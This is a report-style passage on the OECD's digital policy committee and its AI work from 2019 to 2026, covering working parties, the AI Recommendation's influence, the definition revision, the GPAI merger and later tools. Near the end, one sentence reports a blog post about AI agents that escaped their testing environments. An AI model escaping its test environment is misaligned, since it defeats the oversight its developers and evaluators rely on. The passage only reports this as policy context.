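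The working party has delegates nominated by member governments instead of a mix of volunteers. According to the OECD, these delegates are mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy. Business, unions, civil society and the technical community also take part. The working party has its own mandate and a leadership group, called a bureau. It oversees and gives direction to the committee's AI programme, which an expert group could not do.

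Its tasks include analysing national AI policies, assessing the impact of AI, supervising the Observatory's data and studying future technologies. It also helps non-OECD countries apply the OECD's standards. The remaining expert groups now submit their work through it. According to Mizushima's (水島) *2022年秋期 OECD CDEP（デジタル経済政策委員会）会議レポート*, there were three in autumn 2022. They were working on frameworks for assessing risk and tracking incidents, tools for accountability, and ways to measure a country's computing capacity for AI.

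The working party became CDEP's fifth and the only one named after a single technology. This is good evidence that AI had become a permanent subject for the committee, though the other four working parties continued to work on their own subjects.

The working party and the expert group of 2018 and 2019 are both called AIGO for short. The expert group was informal and finished its work before the Council adopted the Recommendation. The working party is an official body that grew out of a different group, the one on national policies. The OECD sometimes uses the name for both in the same document. Its 2024 report on the Recommendation refers to the experts in the phrase "final output document of the AIGO" and to the working party when it mentions a questionnaire sent to "AIGO delegates" in December 2023. The date usually shows which body is meant.

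### How much influence the Recommendation has had

The G20's decision is the most striking evidence of influence, because the G20 includes China and India, neither of which had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023. But Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019 and, according to the OECD's book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, had already proposed a focus on AI for that year. Japan had brought the subject to the G7 and then to the OECD, and the presidency put it in a position to bring the result to the G20. The other members still had to find the text acceptable, and its breadth must have helped. One press item from May 2019, *America and its economic allies have announced five "democratic" principles for AI*, contrasted the OECD's principles with China's use of face recognition and surveillance. China accepted principles drawn from the same text a few weeks later, which suggests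 that governments can sign up without expecting to change much.

The number of adherents is weaker evidence than it looks. It rose from 42 countries on the first day to 46 in December 2023, eight of them outside the OECD, according to the OECD's report to the Council on implementation (OECD, 2024). The four new adherents were Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. All six non-members that signed in 2019 were hoping to join the OECD, and adhering to its standards is a good way to show suitability for membership. Two of them, Colombia and Costa Rica, had become members by December 2023.

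The OECD reports that only a few countries had national AI strategies in 2017 and that 41 adherents had one by January 2024, when its database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Most of the strategies share themes with the Recommendation, but this is weak evidence of its influence. Almost any national AI strategy would mention research, skills or well-being, and many governments would have written one without the Recommendation. Other bodies were also publishing principles at the time. The IEEE, whose representative sat in the expert group, had started its own project on AI ethics in April 2016.

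The case is much stronger where governments and international bodies have reused the OECD's words. Korea built the principles into its national strategy and ethical standards, and Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for their public sectors. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, as the OECD Council revised it in 2023. Because both texts are binding, the definition, which began in one of the experts' subgroups, may well have had more legal effect than any of the five principles.

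The Privacy Guidelines influenced national laws even though they were not legally binding, so the most common objection to the Recommendation, that it binds nobody, is not decisive. Its vagueness is a more serious problem. Some adherents told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such high-level principles into practical measures. Several thought the principles would not be enough to deal with the risks of AI without regulation.

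Another objection concerns who wrote the 2019 text. Most of the governments in the expert group were from rich countries, and the text mentions developing countries only once, in the recommendation on international co-operation. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Peru have still adhered to it, which suggests that they found little to object to, but they might have written it differently. For instance, a country that imports most of its AI systems might have wanted more about the duties of foreign suppliers.

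Finally, the effects are hard to measure. The database depends on what governments report about themselves, and counting initiatives does not reveal whether AI systems became fairer or easier to challenge. The committee that proposed the Recommendation also monitors it. Its December 2023 questionnaire received few replies on some points. The OECD writes that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, but the chart for that question aggregates answers from only seven of the 46 adherents, and the chart on opportunities covers seventeen.

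In the 2024 report, the OECD also identified a shortcoming. Speakers at the 2016 forum had worried about jobs, but the OECD found that governments' efforts to monitor the effects of AI on the labour market "appear limited to date".

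## The Digital Policy Committee and its work on AI, 2022 to 2026

### The Gran Canaria ministerial

CDEP met at ministerial level in Gran Canaria, Spain, on 14 and 15 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first three themes in the OECD's *Ministerial Programme* (2022) are the global economy, societies, and people, and the fourth is "Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies". AI had not been a theme at the Cancún ministerial six years earlier.

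AI still took up little of the programme, with only one of the thirteen parallel sessions in the OECD's *Chair's summary* (2022) devoted to AI policy. Others dealt with subjects such as mobile networks, disinformation and consumer protection. Speakers on the AI panel discussed ChatGPT, which had just been released, and pointed out that governments had so far written AI rules for systems with a specific purpose, so general-purpose systems might need new ones. They also wanted the OECD to help make countries' methods of risk management and incident reporting compatible, which it spent much of the next few years trying to do.

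The most concrete results concerned the committee's older subjects. The OECD launched four Recommendations on digital security, including one on how to handle newly discovered vulnerabilities. After two years of preparation, ministers also adopted a Declaration on governments' access to personal data held by companies. In it, OECD countries recognised that they follow the same principles to protect privacy when their police and security agencies obtain such data. Japan's privacy regulator had raised this issue in 2020.

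On the second day, the 38 members, the European Union, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania adopted the OECD's *Declaration on a Trusted, Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future* (2022). It calls on the OECD, through CDEP, to give guidance on using AI in all sectors, develop workable frameworks for governing it, and monitor incidents. AI is one item in a long list that also covers connectivity, online safety and digital divides.

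### The second renaming

CDEP became the Digital Policy Committee in early 2024, probably between January and the start of April. The terms of reference for AI experts that the OECD published on 17 July 2024 give only the year of the change. But in a paper for the Council dated 12 April, the OECD (2024) mentions a meeting of the Digital Policy Committee on 3 and 4 April and explains in a footnote that this is the new name of CDEP. The World Privacy Forum's undated notice of an April meeting, *OECD Digital Policy Committee Meeting*, still adds "Formerly CDEP".

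Later documents use the new name when describing earlier events. In its background note to the AI Recommendation, for example, the OECD writes that the DPC agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group and approved a new definition of AI in October 2023, although the committee was called CDEP on both dates.

None of these documents gives a reason for the change, cites a Council decision on it or mentions a new mandate. The last mandate revision that the OECD has publicly described seems to be the one from 2018. A new mandate may well have come with the new name, since the search for the previous name began in a year when delegates were discussing renewal, but this is a guess.

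The loss of the word "economy" is easier to interpret. The OECD probably wanted a name that fitted work on children's safety or disinformation as well as markets, though this is again an inference. Two of the four themes in Gran Canaria were societies and people. The Cancún Declaration of 2016 was about the "digital economy", while its successor was about a "digital future". In *Inside the OECD*, Yoichi Iida had already described the committee's subject as "the digital transformation". However, the OECD had billed the Gran Canaria meeting as a "Digital Economy Ministerial", so the old term was still in use then. The new name does not include "AI" either.

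### Working parties and participants

The phrase "digital economy" also disappeared from the working parties' names. The table lists their current names, taken from the OECD's participation plan, and the earlier bodies they appear to continue.

| Current working party | Earlier name |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO) | None; CDEP created it in 2022 |
| Connectivity Services and Infrastructures (CSI) | Communication Infrastructures and Services Policy |
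| Data Governance and Privacy (DGP) | Data Governance and Privacy in the Digital Economy |
| Digital Economics, Measurement, and Analysis (DEMA) | Measurement and Analysis of the Digital Economy |
| Digital Security (DS) | Security in the Digital Economy |

The new names did not change the division of labour much. The security working party, for instance, still looks for ways to make digital activities safer without losing their economic benefits, and according to the OECD it works with the privacy working party. In January 2026 the OECD's official list of its bodies still showed five groups under the committee.

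Countries outside the OECD can take part at three levels. The highest is Associate, which no country holds. An Associate must, among other things, adhere to eleven Recommendations, including the Privacy Guidelines and the one on AI, and to the Cancún and Canary Islands Declarations. The Participants, at the next level, are Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and, nominally, Russia. Twenty-four other countries are Invitees, who may attend individual meetings or discussions when the committee asks them. Candidates for OECD membership have a separate right to attend everything except confidential sessions, but take no part in decisions.

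Russia had been on the list since 1995, but the Council suspended Russia and Belarus from all OECD bodies on 8 March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. China remains an Invitee because it has not taken up its invitation to become a Participant. The most recent decision in the plan dates from May 2023, but the plan uses the committee's new name. So the OECD apparently reissued the plan in 2024 or later without changing either country's position.

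Iida introduced himself as the committee's chair at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway in June 2025, more than five years after his election. It is less certain who chairs the committee at the end of 2026.

### The strategy of April 2024

The Council paper of April 2024 set out a strategy for all of the OECD's digital work. The Secretary-General had revised it after two Council discussions that spring and again after the committee's April meeting. It ends with a draft conclusion for the Council to adopt, so it is best read as a late draft that governments had helped shape.

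The paper sets out five core areas: connectivity and infrastructure, data and data flows, AI and emerging digital technologies, safety and security, and measurement. They match the five working parties almost exactly. AI has the most actions, with seven of the seventeen the OECD lists. Data has four, and the other areas have two each. AI is also the only core area that the introduction treats as a goal in its own right, since one of the paper's four aims is to expand the OECD's leadership in governing "AI and other emerging technologies".

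Counting actions is a crude measure, because some are much bigger than others. Two of the AI actions also cover other subjects, one dealing with new technologies in general and the other with guidance in fields from tax administration to health. Still, the paper gives a reason for emphasising AI, calling 2023 a "pivotal year" because generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had become widely available.

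Since 2017 the OECD had co-ordinated its digital work through the Going Digital project, whose fourth phase ran to 2024, but a temporary project could not cover everything the committees were doing. The strategy also proposed a task force of directors under the Secretary-General and an annual report to the Council. The Secretariat had already given the Council overviews of the AI work in September 2023 and March 2024.

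Because of AI's importance, other parts of the OECD also worked on it. Several committees and directorates contributed to a series of AI papers that began in September 2023, on subjects including finance, employment and skills. The strategy suggested that the committee's AI observatory could become the hub for all this work, with each directorate owning a space on the site.

The paper admits that some of its proposals would need extra money, and it does not say where the money would come from.

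### How a new definition became official

The OECD revised its definition of an "AI system" faster than usual because governments were in a hurry. Normally a working party finishes a draft, the committee considers it later, and the Council acts after that. This time the committee approved the draft in a joint session with AIGO on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

The 2019 definition covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A chatbot fits this awkwardly. What it produces is an essay or a picture, and nobody has written down all of its objectives, some of which are implicit in its training. According to the OECD, the new wording:

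- allows objectives to be explicit or implicit
- recognises that input can come from people or machines
- adds "content" to the possible outputs
- replaces "real" environments with "physical" ones, since a virtual environment is arguably real too
- reflects the fact that some systems continue to change after deployment.

The OECD's only explanation for the timing is that there was a "window of opportunity". This probably refers to the EU's negotiations over the final text of its AI Act, which adopted the definition. A few months later, adopting it would have required the EU to amend a finished law.

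Revising the rest of the Recommendation took longer. AIGO prepared the five-year report to the Council and proposed changes based on it, which ministers adopted on 3 May 2024. Under the revised principles on safety, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The text also covers disinformation and misuse, whether deliberate or accidental, and now refers explicitly to environmental sustainability. Traceability and risk management moved from the principle on robustness and safety to the one on accountability, which ties record-keeping more closely to responsibility for a system.

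The revision left the ten-part structure alone, and the Recommendation is still non-binding.

### The merger with GPAI

Two months later the OECD combined its AI work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada and France had conceived GPAI during their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019, and it started in June 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD. So for four years, two groups of governments with overlapping members worked on trustworthy AI at the OECD.

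India, which chaired GPAI that year, hosted the summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024 where the merger was announced. The new partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 member countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU also belongs to it. According to the OECD, Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries.

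In a letter to the United Nations, the OECD (2024) wrote that GPAI brings countries together "on an equal footing". This matters most for India, which is a full member of GPAI but only an Invitee to the committee, where it attends when asked. The merger gave the OECD a way to work with India on AI without waiting for India to join the committee's regular business. It did not do the same for China, which is not a member of GPAI.

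GPAI seems to have remained separate from the committee. The number of subsidiary bodies stayed at five, and the terms of reference from July 2024 list GPAI meetings separately from those of the committee and AIGO. So governments can now steer the OECD's work on AI through both the committee and GPAI, but the committee remains the one with formal duties under the Recommendation.

### AI tools and reports since 2025

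After revising the principles, the OECD turned mostly to tools for applying them. It is not always clear who is responsible for a tool. Normally the Secretariat writes a paper and a committee approves it, as the OECD (2025) states in a paper that the DPC and the industry committee approved in November 2025. For AI, the OECD's web page *Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO)* also lists outputs. The list includes the GPAI merger and a G7 project, so an entry shows that AIGO has some connection with the work, but not that AIGO produced it.

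| Output | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process | The G7 launched it; the OECD hosts it, and it is on AIGO's list |
| Common framework for reporting AI incidents | Probably AIGO, with the Secretariat |
| AI Capability Indicators | The Secretariat; on AIGO's list |
| OECD.AI Index | Probably the Secretariat, under AIGO |
| AI Policy Toolkit | GPAI delegates and the Secretariat, on Costa Rica's initiative |
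| *Agentic AI in organisations* | The Secretariat, under the GPAI label |

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to try to agree on how to handle generative AI. Its reporting framework opened in February 2025 and lets organisations that develop advanced AI submit comparable reports on how they manage risks. A second version was in use by November 2026, when the observatory published the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the first in a series of posts about the reports submitted under it. Reporting is voluntary, and organisations describe their own practices. Readers can compare which tests companies mention but cannot judge from the reports how well the companies carry them out.

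The framework for incidents is meant to make countries' figures comparable. Nobody can add them up if one country counts a wrongful arrest based on face recognition as an AI incident and another records it as a police error. AIGO's list includes a paper defining incidents and hazards, and the common reporting framework, which countries can adapt to their own laws. This responds fairly directly to what the panel in Gran Canaria had asked for.

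The capability indicators compare what AI can do with human abilities. The OECD published them as a beta version, which was sensible given how quickly AI is changing. The OECD says the index measures trustworthy AI based on the Recommendation's ten principles, and the observatory now uses it to assess how far countries have implemented those principles. The index could reveal more than a count of policy initiatives, though it can only cover areas where data exist.

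The Toolkit came from Costa Rica, which found the principles hard to apply. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Marlon Avalos of the country's science ministry said his government had struggled to turn them into a national strategy. He argued that if a stable and well-connected country had this problem, others would too. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* (2025), Lucia Rossi of the Secretariat said that work had started with the GPAI delegates, with support from countries including Japan, the UK, France and Korea. The OECD planned an online self-assessment for governments, linked to policy examples from comparable countries. It would hold workshops in Asia, Africa and Latin America to design the tool, beginning with South-East Asian countries in Thailand. By December 2026 the observatory offered an "AI Policy Toolkit"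 that helps users map their policies, set priorities and look up examples. This seems to be the finished product under a shorter name.

At the same session, Anne Rachel Ng, who heads Niger's agency for the information society, said that only 22% of Africans had broadband, a problem that a toolkit cannot solve. For many of the countries the Toolkit is meant to help, the committee's work on networks may matter more than its work on AI.

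In September 2026 the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* reported on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors about how they develop, use and keep control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. By December a post on the observatory's blog, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, had discussed agents that escaped from their testing environments. Posts on the blog express personal opinions and do not commit the committee or the Secretariat. The incidents involved systems very different from those the experts of 2018 had in mind, but the committee has not yet proposed a legal instrument specifically about agents.

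### Work outside AI

The committee's clearest formal result of 2025 concerned the environment rather than AI. On 4 June the Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Digital Technologies and the Environment* (2025), which replaced an older Recommendation on information technology and the environment. According to the text, the Council acted "On the proposal of the Digital Policy Committee".

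The Recommendation asks governments to consider the whole life of digital technology, from mining the raw materials to dealing with electronic waste. It asks them to look at three kinds of effect: direct ones, such as the electricity a data centre uses; the effects of applying the technology elsewhere, for example to save water; and changes in behaviour. These changes include rebound effects, where a more efficient technology leads people to use so much more of it that they lose the saving. The Recommendation also asks governments to agree on common ways to measure these effects. A panel in Gran Canaria had identified the lack of common measures as the main gap.

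The Recommendation mentions AI systems only in its definition of digital technologies, as one of several examples. The committee must report on the Recommendation's implementation after five years and then at least every ten years.

The OECD has also continued its work on data. In December 2023 it brought together about 300 experts from more than 40 countries to look for practical solutions to problems with cross-border data flows, such as how payments can comply with different national rules. The OECD (2026) has since published a new edition of its Going Digital policy framework, which still has seven dimensions, including network access, jobs and social prosperity.
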